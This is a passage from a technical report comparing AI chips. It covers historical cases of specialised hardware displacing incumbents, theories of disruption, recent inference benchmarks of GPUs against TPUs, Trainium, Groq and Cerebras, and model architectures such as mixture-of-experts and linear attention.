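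The comparison also favoured the TPU. The K80 was not designed for 8-bit inference, and Google excluded a newer Nvidia design because it lacked error protection for its internal memory. All the CPU results used floating-point arithmetic. Google had also run one application on the CPU with 8-bit numbers, and it was about 3.5 times as fast. If every application had gained as much, the TPU's performance per watt would have fallen to between 12 and 24 times the CPU's. By 2016 Nvidia was selling the P40, with a peak of 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the TPU's.

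Google still needed GPUs and CPUs. The first TPU could not do the floating-point arithmetic that training required, so training stayed on GPUs until Google introduced a TPU for it in 2017. CPUs ran the rest of each application, which could contain millions of lines of code, of which the neural network made up only 100 to 1,500. A server with four TPUs also had two CPUs, and on one application those CPUs worked at 69% of full power to keep the TPUs supplied.

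The short programs also made switching easier. Google's developers wrote them in TensorFlow, a software framework that could translate the same code for a CPU, GPU or TPU. Google had designed both the framework and the chip and was the chip's only customer, so it did not need to persuade anyone else to adopt them.

### How the cases compare

The table adds four contests from the previous section. The advantage is the challenger's over the incumbent around the time the contest began.

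| Contest | Size of advantage | Stability of the workload | Who paid the fixed costs | Software barrier | Years taken | Outcome for the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors against vector supercomputers | Much cheaper, but a single chip was far slower | High | Buyers of PCs and workstations; US government for early parallel machines | High: programs needed rewriting | About 10 to reach a majority | Replacement, except in a small niche |
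| Workstations against Lisp machines | Cheaper, but slower at first | Low: demand for expert systems collapsed | Workstation buyers | Fairly low: Lisp ran on both | About 10 | Replacement |
| Arm against x86 in phones | Less power and lower cost, but slower | High | Phone makers and their suppliers | Low: smartphones had new software | No handover: Arm was there first | Intel kept PCs and most servers |
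| GPUs against CPUs in training | 12 to 72 times the speed | Moderate: networks changed, matrix multiplication stayed | Gamers | Moderate: researchers rewrote code in CUDA | About 5 | Division of labour |
| ASICs against GPUs in Bitcoin mining | Hundreds of times the efficiency | Fixed | Miners, often in advance | Almost none | 1 to 2 | Replacement in Bitcoin |
| TPU against CPUs in Google's inference | 29 times the speed | Moderate | Google | Low: TensorFlow | 15 months to deployment | Division of labour |
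| Graphcore against GPUs | About equal peak speed | Low: models outgrew its memory | Investors | High: new tools | None; SoftBank bought the company after 8 | GPUs kept the market |

The size of a chip's speed advantage does not predict very well whether it will win. Microprocessors won out over Cray supercomputers even though each one was much slower than a Cray. Jouppi and colleagues also mention SPERT-II, a 1995 workstation with a custom neural-network chip for speech recognition. It trained networks 20 times as fast as an ordinary Sun workstation and ran inference 25 times as fast, close to the TPU's lead over the CPU two decades later, but its designers deployed only 25 machines.

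Ordinary processors were improving much faster in 1995 than in 2013 and would have erased SPERT-II's lead sooner, which explains part of the difference. Demand probably mattered more, since SPERT-II served a few research groups, while Google expected voice search to need as much computing as all its other services combined.

In every case where the challenger won, either buyers in another market or the customers who would benefit from it paid for its development. Graphcore had too little of either kind of support. Today's designers of custom AI chips mostly resemble Google in 2013, because companies such as Amazon and OpenAI have enough computing work of their own to use all the chips they have made.

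The need to rewrite software seems to have affected how quickly users switched more than whether they switched. Bitcoin miners and Google, who had the least code to change, switched within two years. Supercomputer users had to divide their programs among many processors and took about ten years. But seven contests are too few to separate the effect of software from other causes. Bitcoin miners, for example, also had the strongest financial incentive to switch.

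### Theories of displacement

The best-known general explanation of such changes is the theory of disruptive innovation, which Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School set out in his 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*. A disruptive product starts out worse by the measures that established customers care about, but it is cheaper, smaller or more convenient. It sells first to people whom the leading companies neglect, then improves until it is good enough for the mainstream. The leading companies see it coming but keep serving their most profitable customers, who don't want it yet. Christensen's main evidence was the disk-drive industry, where makers of large drives repeatedly lost to makers of smaller ones.

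Microprocessors fit this theory well. They were slower than vector processors, sold mostly to people who could never have afforded a Cray, and improved faster. The competition between workstations and Lisp machines also fits, as does much of Arm's history. The specialised chips fit badly, because Bitcoin ASICs and the TPU were far better than the incumbents from the start by the measure their buyers cared about most. The GPU fits only in part. It was developed for games, a market that mattered less to Intel than PC and server processors, but it was already 12 to 72 times as fast as a CPU when researchers began training large networks on it.

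Critics also doubt Christensen's evidence. In a 2014 *New Yorker* article, *The Disruption Machine*, the historian Jill Lepore accused him of hand-picking his cases and judging success over convenient periods. She pointed out that Seagate, a disk-drive maker he had presented as a victim of disruption, remained one of the industry's largest companies. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked his evidence more systematically in their 2015 article *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* They asked experts on each industry whether 77 examples from Christensen's books showed four elements of the theory: incumbents were steadily improving their products, the products had become better than customers needed, the incumbents were able to respond but failed to, and they declined as a result. Only seven examples, or 9%, had all four.

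The survey relied on the judgement of one or a few experts per case, and a theory can be useful without fitting every example exactly. In 2015, Christensen and two co-authors replied to the wider debate that people were calling almost any successful newcomer disruptive, and that the theory applied only to products that began at the cheap end of a market or created a new one. That makes the theory more precise, but it also excludes Bitcoin ASICs and the TPU.

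Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark offered a different explanation in *Architectural Innovation*, a 1990 article about the machines that print circuits onto chips. They distinguished changes to a product's components from changes in how they fit together. Established companies handle new components well but often miss a new way of combining them, because their teams and habits reflect the old one. In the industry they studied, the leading company changed with almost every generation of equipment, even though the technical changes were often small.

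Intel's response to the GPU fits this description. It had the factories, the engineers and all the necessary components, but it tried to build a graphics chip, Larrabee, out of many x86 cores, and cancelled the consumer version in 2009 before selling any. Nvidia's record with AI also fits. It added Tensor Cores, a new component in an existing design, within two years of the first TPU's deployment. But it went to Groq for an inference chip that keeps a model's weights in SRAM, which requires a different arrangement of components. The theory is weakened by the fact that observers can usually tell only afterwards whether a change was architectural. It also explains little about Bitcoin, where GPU makers never seriously tried to compete.

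In their 1999 paper *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein described computing as a series of platforms, sets of standard components around which buyers, sellers and programmers coordinate. Once customers have invested in software and skills for a platform, competitors rarely succeed in challenging it directly, even with better technology. Successful challengers build a platform in a separate market first, then enter the established platform's market. Personal computers, for example, developed among individual users before networks of them took over work from IBM's mainframes.

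This account fits more cases in the table than any other. Microprocessors spread from desktop computers to supercomputers, GPUs from games to neural networks, and Arm from phones to servers. The account also explains why Bitcoin changed so quickly, since miners had almost no existing software to preserve. Google is an exception that matters for AI today, because a company large enough to be its own market can skip the separate market, provided its software can run on the new chip.

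Thompson and Spanuth's formula also accounts for timing, but the slowdown in CPU improvement mattered less for the GPU than their broader argument suggests. Gamers bought millions of GPUs, so the design cost per chip was small. By the formula, a GPU needed to be only about 1.5 times as fast as a CPU, even when CPUs were improving by 48% a year. A 12-fold advantage would have been enough before or after the slowdown. The slowdown matters more for chips made in small numbers, such as SPERT-II.

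### How far the record can be trusted

The seven contests are not independent. The growth in cheap microprocessors displaced both vector supercomputers and Lisp machines, and the GPU appears three times, once as challenger and twice as incumbent. A rule that seems to hold in all seven may therefore rest on only two or three separate events.

The durations also depend on where the counting starts, so the same history can be used to argue that the next change will be fast or slow. For GPUs in neural networks, the time to the 2014 ImageNet contest is ten years counting from the first experiments in 2004, five from the results of Raina and colleagues, and two from AlexNet.

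Hindsight affects which cases people remember. Writers on AI hardware know about AlexNet, but few remember ClearSpeed. Jouppi and colleagues cite two surveys of custom neural-network chips that go back at least 25 years before the TPU, and almost none of those chips found more than a few users. The surveys also leave out designs that companies dropped before production or investors declined to fund. To estimate a challenger's odds, a historian would need a list of every accelerator that someone tried to build in a given period, with its advantage at launch and its eventual sales. Without that list, nobody can say how many chips with a tenfold advantage failed for each one that succeeded.

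## Benchmarks of specialised inference chips against GPUs

Several chips designed mainly for inference are now in commercial use, and outside testers have begun benchmarking some of them against GPUs. The chips beat GPUs in some tests and lose in others, often on the same model, depending on how quickly the system must respond to each user.

### Speed for each user and output for all

Larger batches raise a chip's total output but slow down each user's answer, so testers try a range of batch sizes and plot the results as a curve. The horizontal axis shows tokens per second for each user, which engineers call interactivity. The vertical axis shows total tokens per second per chip, per megawatt or per dollar.

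Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives results for a Rubin system at two loads. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 per user. With five, it produced only 804 tokens per second, but each user got 161. 90% of requests received their first token within 9.2 seconds at the higher load and within 0.2 seconds at the lower one.

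Two chips' curves can cross, so a claim that one is "twice as fast" means little without the speed per user at which they were compared. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) gives an example using only GPUs. A GB300 system, from the generation before Rubin, processed about 240 tokens per second per GPU while each user got 154 tokens per second. An older B200 server with unusual software gave its single user 340 tokens per second, but processed only 160 per GPU. A company that summarises documents overnight would choose the GB300, while one that runs a voice assistant might need the B200.

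### The test programmes

MLPerf Inference, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is the longest-running of the main programmes. Chip makers and their customers run its tests on their own systems and submit the results for peer review. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) describes the tests as neutral between chip designs, but GPU makers have recently competed mostly with each other. Google entered a TPU in the April 2025 round but skipped the next two, according to Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. Cerebras was also missing from version 6.0 in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. A company can stay away because it expects to lose, or because it rents out its own chips and doesn't need the publicity.

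HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports entries from AMD, Nvidia and Intel in version 6.1 of the benchmark, published in September 2026. AMD had the highest total on the DeepSeek-R1 model with a cluster of 512 GPUs, but Nvidia's Blackwell entries used 288. A 72-GPU Rubin system was 95% faster than a GB300.

In November 2026 MLCommons added MLPerf Endpoints, which tests systems on AI agents' work and publishes whole performance curves. Nvidia (2026) compared two systems at the points on their curves where each user gets at least 50 tokens per second from Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights. A system with 32 Rubin GPUs produced 41,414 tokens per second on 101 kilowatts, while a GB300 system with 48 GPUs produced 2,210 on 60 kilowatts. Rubin therefore produced 11 times as many tokens per kilowatt and 28 times as many per GPU. Rubin has only about two and a half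 times the memory bandwidth, so the chip itself can hardly explain a 28-fold gap. Software and settings probably account for much of it, since the GB300 system was handling 48 requests at once and the Rubin system 1,024. MLCommons had not yet verified the Rubin result when Nvidia published the comparison.

SemiAnalysis runs the second programme, InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX). It tests open models continuously as the software changes, often with help from the chip makers' engineers, and converts speed into cost using SemiAnalysis's own estimates of what each chip costs to own. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) added a test that replays coding agents' sessions. The first set of recordings came from 393 Claude Code sessions, according to *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026). The median request had about 142,000 tokens of input and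 444 of output. Most of that input repeats earlier turns, so a system that can keep large KV caches has an advantage.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, sends prompts to online services and times the answers. The timings reflect what a customer experiences, including delays in the provider's software, but not how many chips or how much power the provider used. The company also tests servers and racks directly. Its *Testing inference at all system scales* lists throughput, latency, cost and power among the measurements for those tests.

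### Groq 3 LPX

The Groq 3 LPX, Nvidia's rack of 256 SRAM chips, is designed for the right-hand end of the curve. Its compiler divides each matrix among the chips, and each chip sends its results in 320-byte packets as soon as each packet is full, while calculating the rest. On most systems, chips spend time checking with each other that the data is ready and that a link is free, which can take longer than the transfer itself when the batch is small. The compiler's fixed schedule avoids this delay.

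Artificial Analysis tested the rack on Gemma 4 31B, a dense model from Google with 31 billion weights. Nvidia reports a median of 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context and 3,382 with 10,000. At 8 bits per weight, the whole rack could read this model from SRAM in less than a microsecond, but each token took about 290 microseconds. The chips probably spent most of the remaining time exchanging data and waiting for one step to finish before starting the next, as Davies and colleagues' model predicts. That would also explain why a tenfold increase in context made no noticeable difference to speed.

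Nvidia says its Groq 3 LPX was four times as fast as the nearest competitor on the same test. However, StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that the LPX was a private, pre-release system in Nvidia's own data centre, while the competing figures came from live public services. A private system doesn't have to divide its capacity among customers, so some of the lead may disappear when cloud companies offer the LPX to the public.

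The test also measured speed for each user, and a rack's total output is much less impressive. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports that Nvidia, at the Hot Chips conference, gave a figure of 11,000 tokens per second per rack for the same model, only about three times what one user received in the Artificial Analysis test. By the earlier calculation, a single Rubin GPU could in theory produce about 21,700 tokens per second from a model more than twice as large, if it served 325 users with short contexts at 67 tokens per second each. Nvidia's own curves for Rubin with LPX racks show the same trade-off, with more work on the LPX raising the speed for each user by up to five times but lowering total efficiency.

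### Splitting each token between GPUs and LPX racks

Small models such as Gemma fit on one LPX rack, but the largest do not. A model with a trillion weights takes 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight:

$$\frac{10^{12} \times 0.5 \text{ bytes}}{128 \times 10^{9} \text{ bytes per rack}} = 3.9 \text{ racks}$$

The trillion-weight model therefore needs four racks, or 1,024 chips, which leaves 12 gigabytes for everything besides the weights. Nvidia's 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for every 16 weights, which adds about half a bit per weight and brings the total to five racks. Kimi K3 would need 11 racks even without the scaling factors. A single rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, according to Nvidia, so the trillion-weight model would fill less than 3% of that memory.

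The LPX racks would have almost no room left for KV caches, so Nvidia keeps those on the GPUs and splits every layer of the model between the two kinds of chip:

1. The Rubin GPUs run prefill on the prompt and store its KV cache in HBM.
2. To produce the next token, the GPUs compute attention for the first layer, using the stored keys and values.
3. They send the result, a list of several thousand numbers, to the LPX racks.
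4. The LPX chips multiply the list by the layer's feed-forward weights, which they hold in SRAM, and send the answer back. In a mixture-of-experts model, they use only the experts chosen for that token.
5. The GPUs compute attention for the next layer, and the exchange repeats until the last layer, when the system picks the token.

This split works because the feed-forward weights stay fixed and all users share them, while every user has a separate cache that keeps growing. The lists passed between the racks are small. A list of 8,000 two-byte numbers takes 16 kilobytes, while the cache for one long conversation can take tens of gigabytes. But the lists have to cross between the racks for every token, and the LPX chips run on a fixed schedule that the GPUs can't follow exactly. Nvidia puts an FPGA between them to handle the difference in timing, and divides users into small groups so that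 the GPUs can compute attention for one group while the LPX chips work on another.

Nvidia offers two simpler arrangements. In one, the GPUs run only prefill and the LPX chips do all the decoding. In the other, called speculative decoding, the LPX chips run a small model that guesses the next few tokens, and the GPUs use the large model to check all the guesses in one pass. The system discards wrong guesses, so the answer is as good as the large model's own. The GPUs can get several tokens each time they read the weights, and the LPX chips have to hold only the small model.

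Nvidia claims that the combined system delivers up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of its GB200 racks on trillion-weight models, at 400 tokens per second per user and with 400,000 tokens of context. A related Nvidia chart is a projection for a version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS model scaled up to two trillion weights. The Artificial Analysis test can't confirm the claim or the projection, because it used a model small enough for the LPX to hold by itself.

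Comparing systems at 400 tokens per second also makes the ratio larger. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares GPUs at 200 tokens per second per user. In the AgentX test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, none of the four GPU systems with data could reach 200. In a simpler test with 8,000 tokens of input, the GB200 could, but at $5.92 per million tokens, while the newer B300 cost $1.41. Almost any competitor will look many times better than a system near the end of its range, so the comparison is useful to a buyer who needs 400 tokens per second but not to one who needs 50.

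### Cerebras, and faster software for GPUs

Chip makers normally cut each silicon wafer into dozens of chips. Cerebras leaves the wafer whole, so data can travel between distant parts of a model without leaving the silicon. Its CS-3 system has about 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM, with a total bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis. A trillion-weight model at 4 bits takes up 500 gigabytes, so it needs 12 wafers, compared with about 1,000 Groq chips.

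ServeTheHome thinks the unnamed competitor in Nvidia's Gemma comparison was probably a Cerebras CS-3. If so, the CS-3 generated roughly 850 tokens per second for each user, far more than most GPU services. But this single measurement doesn't show whether Cerebras produces tokens cheaply, which also depends on how much power the system used and how many users it served at that speed.

SemiAnalysis argues that Cerebras can serve a dense 70-billion-parameter model faster than any eight-GPU server. Eight B200s can together read 64 terabytes per second from memory, which limits a model of this size at 8 bits to about 900 tokens per second for one user without speculative decoding. Better software can bring the GPUs closer to this limit but can't raise it.

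However, GPUs usually run far below their limit, partly because starting thousands of small programs causes delays. Software called TileRT recovers some of the lost speed by compiling all of decode into one program that stays on the GPU. On GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion weights, it generated 494 tokens per second for a single user with short prompts. That was almost twice the best result from conventional software, but still well below the roughly 1,500 that memory bandwidth would have allowed.

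TileRT borrows the main idea of Groq's and Cerebras's chips, planning the work in advance, and has some of their drawbacks. Each server handles only one request at a time, and engineers have to adapt the program to every new model design. But the Chinese companies Xiaomi and Z.ai already use it to sell a fast service on GPUs. When few customers want the fast service, an operator can use the same GPUs for ordinary requests, while a company that bought too many LPX or Cerebras systems would have to leave some idle. GPUs could therefore absorb the rival design through software as well, if their owners copy enough of it to keep customers who want more speed but not the maximum.

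### TPUs and Trainium

Google's and Amazon's chips compete with GPUs across most of the curve. In September 2026, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, published the first outside inference results for Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU. They ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, at 8 bits on all three chips:

| Measure | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
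|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens per second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens per second per chip at 20 tokens per second for each user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token with 256 requests at once | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |

Ironwood's advantage comes mainly from its price. It produced about 5% more tokens per chip than the GPUs at the slowest speed and fewer at most speeds, but its lower hourly cost gave it up to 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200. This agrees with Epoch AI's price comparison, in which Google's advantage came largely from avoiding Nvidia's margin.

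The test conditions were also fairly favourable to the TPU. Ironwood has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, and GPUs stay ahead for users who accept the small loss of quality that 4-bit arithmetic brings. The test left out a common GPU technique, running prefill and decode on separate chips. A GB300 rack that used it produced about 30% more output per dollar than Ironwood at moderate response times. Google has used the technique on its own TPUs for years but had not finished the version for outside customers, so Ibarra and colleagues expect the gap to close.

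A TPU's performance depends more on the choice of model than a GPU's does. Ironwood's grids are 256 cells wide, and the compiler fills any unused width with zeros. Llama 3 8B splits its attention into pieces 128 numbers wide, so the grids do useful work at half their peak rate at most during attention. OpenAI's GPT-OSS uses pieces 64 wide, which lowers the limit to a quarter. A GPU multiplies smaller blocks and loses little on either model. Google began with Qwen3.5, and Ibarra and colleagues think it makes sense to start with models that suit the hardware. Results on less suitable models could be worse until engineers write new software for them.

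Google's newer inference chip, the TPU 8i, adds the 4-bit arithmetic that Ironwood lacks, and its 384 megabytes of SRAM can hold part of the KV cache. Ibarra and colleagues expect it to compete with Rubin, based on its design rather than a test. They do not estimate how much of any improvement would come from specialising the chip for inference rather than from newer circuits that Google could also have put in a chip for both training and inference.

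Amazon has kept a single chip design for training and inference. Its Trainium3 treats blocks of a matrix as the basic unit of work, whereas GPUs were first built around thousands of separate threads and later gained circuits for handling blocks. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Trainium3 finished 4% ahead of a GB300 rack on a 744-billion-weight GLM model and did up to 2.28 times as much work per dollar, though the GB300 produced its first token sooner. If both figures describe the same operating point, lower cost accounts for nearly all of the per-dollar advantage. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) argue in *AWS Challenger* that the chip's design also contributes. Amazon submitted the results itself, and Faisal describes them as a preview.

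In OpenAI's own tests, reported in August 2026, its Jalapeño chip beat the GB300 in work per unit of power and in response speed. Jalapeño draws 700 watts, and its lead was largest on the largest model tested, one of Moonshot's Kimi models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed*). The chip can't train models.

The TPU, Trainium and Jalapeño comparisons all used Blackwell GPUs, although Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin by August. If Rubin is 95% faster than the GB300, as in MLPerf Inference, and costs the same to own, Trainium3's lead would shrink from 2.28 times to about 1.2 times. If Rubin costs one and a half times as much to own, the lead would be about 1.75 times. These estimates are rough because Rubin's advantage in AgentX could differ from its advantage in MLPerf, but they suggest that Rubin could remove much of the lead without a price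 cut.

### Chips with one model built in

Taalas goes further than any of these companies by building a model's weights into the chip's circuits, which mostly avoids the bandwidth limit on decode. Taalas says its first chip, which contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, gives one user about 17,000 tokens per second. That is five times the LPX result, but for a model about a quarter of the size. Taalas also stored the weights in very few bits, which made the answers somewhat worse.

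Meta released that model in July 2024, 19 months before Taalas presented the chip in February 2026. Taalas now promises delivery in two months, but such a chip will still have a short working life if customers soon want a newer model. By August 2026, SemiAnalysis had already dropped GLM-5.1 from its main tests because a newer version had replaced it.

A simple calculation shows how much better the chip has to be. Suppose that a GPU works for 48 months and moves to each new model as it appears. A hard-wired chip at the same price works only from the third month after its model's release until customers leave. To produce as many tokens over its life, it must be faster by a factor of

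$$s = \frac{48}{M - 2}$$

where *M* is the number of months for which customers want the model. The factor is 12 if they want it for six months, 4.8 for a year and 2.2 for two years. It refers to total output for the same money, so the 17,000 tokens per second for one user can't show whether Taalas meets it. The calculation also leaves out electricity, which should favour the hard-wired chip.

At eight billion weights per chip, a trillion-weight model would need 125 chips, each with different weights and therefore its own version of the circuit. Denser chips would reduce the number, but the operator would still have to replace all of them to run a new model.

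Hard-wired chips therefore suit jobs where a small model stays good enough for years, such as transcribing speech or sorting messages. They might also suit speculative decoding, if AMD combines them with its GPUs. An outdated small model would guess wrong more often, which would slow the system, but the large model on the GPUs would still correct every mistake.

### What the tests leave out

Cost figures depend on the prices the tester assumes. For the Ironwood comparison, Ibarra and colleagues used the price an outside buyer would pay. When they used Google's internal cost of $1.03 per chip-hour instead, the TPU's largest advantage over the B200 rose from 50% to 77% with no change in speed. MLPerf avoids this problem by reporting speed and power, so buyers have to find prices elsewhere.

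Sellers can also choose different settings for each chip. At its 2026 conference, Nvidia used InferenceX data to show the GB300 with 35 times lower cost per token than its older Hopper GPUs. The GB300 ran at 4 bits with speculative decoding, while Hopper ran at 8 bits. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) argues that the company's MI355X often matches or beats the GB300 when both run in the same mode. AMD is not neutral, but InferenceX publishes the settings, so readers can check them.

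Software can change the ranking within months. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Nvidia's programmers made the same hardware up to 1.6 times as fast between the April and September rounds of MLPerf, a bigger gain than Ironwood's 50% lead over the B200 at an outside buyer's costs. Google's engineers were also finding gains, including a change to how a TPU stores the KV cache that raised throughput by 16.5% in a busy service. The public tests also use open models, while the largest AI companies run private models on software they have tuned themselves, so the chips may rank differently for them.

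A benchmark keeps each chip busy for the length of the test, but demand in a real service rises and falls. A chip that is busy half the time costs about twice as much per token as one that is always busy. An operator can give idle GPUs other work, including training, but an LPX rack can do only inference, and a Taalas chip can run only one model. A specialised chip with a twofold advantage in a test could therefore lose all of it, unless its owner has enough steady demand to keep it busy.

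## Experiments with alternatives to the dense transformer

Most of the open models in those benchmarks are no longer dense transformers. A dense transformer uses all its weights for every token and compares each token with all the earlier ones in every layer. According to figures compiled in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro use less than 4% of their weights per token. Most of their layers also work from a compressed or selected version of the earlier text. Such changes alter how much arithmetic, memory and bandwidth a model needs, so they could make the GPU a better or worse fit even without a new chip.

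### Mixture-of-experts models

Each layer of a transformer applies feed-forward matrices after attention, and these matrices hold most of the model's weights. A mixture-of-experts model divides them into experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, and the layer runs only the highest-scoring ones and combines their outputs. Kimi K3 runs 16 of 896 experts, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

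How well a mixture-of-experts model compares with a dense one depends on what the experimenters hold equal. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) compares two models trained on the same trillion tokens, a dense one with 6.1 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion weights for each token. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the training compute, but it needed almost three times as much memory to store its weights.

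Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*. They held total weights, training compute and data equal, and also tuned the dense models' proportions. A mixture-of-experts model does less arithmetic per token, so the same compute covers more tokens. To keep the amount of distinct text equal, they trained the mixture-of-experts models on some of it more than once. They trained nearly 200 models with about two billion weights and more than 50 with about seven billion. The mixture-of-experts models that used about 20% of their weights per token outperformed the dense models.

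Kimi K3's much smaller share suggests that its developer, Moonshot, would rather pay for extra memory than for extra arithmetic. The smaller share also makes it harder to keep the GPU's arithmetic units busy. A Rubin GPU needs 456 users to stay busy on a dense model, but about 25,000 when one expert in 56 is in use.

A chip with more memory and less arithmetic would therefore suit these models better than a GPU does. SRAM chips suit them badly, since Kimi K3 would fill 11 Groq racks but only about five Rubin GPUs at 4 bits per weight. The experts are also spread over many chips, so tokens have to travel from chip to chip. DeepSeek calculates in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that one gigabyte per second of network bandwidth is enough to keep up with 6.1 trillion calculations per second in its largest model, and that more than this brings diminishing returns. Overlapping the transfers with the arithmetic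 made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips.

### Sparse attention

In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. DeepSeek's version, introduced in 2025, adds a small indexer to the attention layer. The indexer compares short, low-precision queries and keys to score all the earlier tokens with little computation, and the main attention then uses only the tokens with the highest scores.

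DeepSeek V4 compresses the cache first. Some layers merge every few tokens into one entry and let the indexer choose which entries to read. Others merge far more tokens into each entry and read all the entries. Both kinds of layer also read the most recent tokens uncompressed. With a million tokens of context, V4 Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token and 10% as much KV cache as DeepSeek's previous model. The next version also shares cache entries between layers and stores them at 4-bit precision. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a long-range cache of 890 bytes per token, while Llama 2 70B needs about 330,000. Lengthening V4.1-Flash's context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises its arithmetic per token by only a quarter.

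These models also differ from their predecessors in size and training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of sparse attention on quality. Alibaba's Qwen team made a more controlled comparison in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). The team started with a model in which a quarter of the layers used full attention, converted those layers to sparse attention during the last 200 billion tokens of training, and compared the result with a version that kept full attention. The sparse layers attended to about 2,048 tokens, however long the context.

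The sparse version averaged 76.8% on eight general benchmarks, compared with 75.9% for the full-attention version. On a test of finding repeated items in a long conversation, the sparse version scored about one point lower at 128,000 tokens and ten points higher at 512,000. At a million tokens, its attention ran 7.6 times as fast in prefill and 4.9 times as fast in decode, but it was no faster below about 64,000 tokens.

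Sparse attention has theoretical limits. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that a single sparse layer has trouble finding two numbers in a list that add up to a target, which a full-attention layer can do. Real models have dozens of layers, and the Qwen results show no obvious sign of the weakness.

Qwen's version reduces arithmetic and bandwidth but not the memory capacity needed, because the indexer might select any token, so the system has to keep them all. It also makes memory access less predictable. Groq's fixed schedule can't accommodate tokens that the indexer selects during the run, but a GPU is flexible enough to fetch them as needed.

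DeepSeek's compression, on the other hand, helps SRAM chips. With 4-bit weights and their scaling factors, the main part of V4.1-Flash would take up about 310 gigabytes and would need three Groq racks. The remaining space in those racks could hold the long-range caches of about 800 conversations of 100,000 tokens each. One rack holding the 70-billion-weight dense model has room for only two or three such conversations.

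### Linear attention, state-space models and hybrids

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a matrix of fixed size, the state. Each new token changes the state, and the layer answers a query by multiplying it by the state. The Qwen models use a form called Gated DeltaNet:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

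Here *S* is the state, *q*, *k* and *v* are the token's query, key and value, *y* is the layer's output, and *I* is the identity matrix. The model calculates α and β, both between 0 and 1, from the token. α controls how much of the old state fades. The rest of the formula moves the value already stored under the key towards the new one, by an amount that depends on β. When a similar key appears later in the text, the layer therefore corrects the old entry instead of adding to it.

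State-space models have a similar design but come from the mathematics of systems that change over time. Early versions treated every token the same way. In Mamba, published by Albert Gu and Tri Dao in 2023, each token determines how much of the state the model keeps, how much it writes to the state and how much it reads from it. Its successor, Mamba-2, updates its state much like linear attention in which older information fades.

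A fixed-size state can't keep every detail of a long text. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained several kinds of model, with eight billion weights each, on the same data. Pure Mamba models matched the transformer on many tasks but were worse at copying text and learning from examples in the prompt. A hybrid in which only 7% of the layers used attention beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. Nvidia later built its Nemotron-H models as hybrids of Mamba and attention.

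Later experiments had similar results. The Qwen team trained three mixture-of-experts models with 25 billion weights on the same 480 billion tokens. The first used full attention in every layer and averaged 49.9% on nine benchmarks. The second used full attention in one layer out of four and limited attention in the rest to the last 128 tokens, and it averaged 51.2%. The third also used full attention in one layer out of four, but used Gated DeltaNet in the rest, and it averaged 53.8%. It beat the first model on eight of the nine benchmarks and lost by about a point on one of the two coding tests.

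In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Moonshot also found that a hybrid of linear and full attention beat full attention alone on every task they tested, with the same training recipe. The hybrid used up to 75% less KV cache and decoded up to six times as fast at a context length of a million tokens. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) fitted curves of training loss against compute and found that hybrids had lower loss for the same compute across the whole range. With large compute budgets, even seven linear layers for each full-attention layer worked well.

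It is odd that a model with less access to the text does better. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy* finds that even an enormous number of linear layers adds very little to what full-attention layers can compute in principle, so the advantage probably lies in what a model learns easily from limited training. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) offers a partial explanation: the linear layers determine what to look for, and the full-attention layers find it.

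### The KV cache at 100,000 tokens

The effect on memory is easy to calculate for a model with the shape of Llama 2 70B. By the earlier cache formula, one full-attention layer stores

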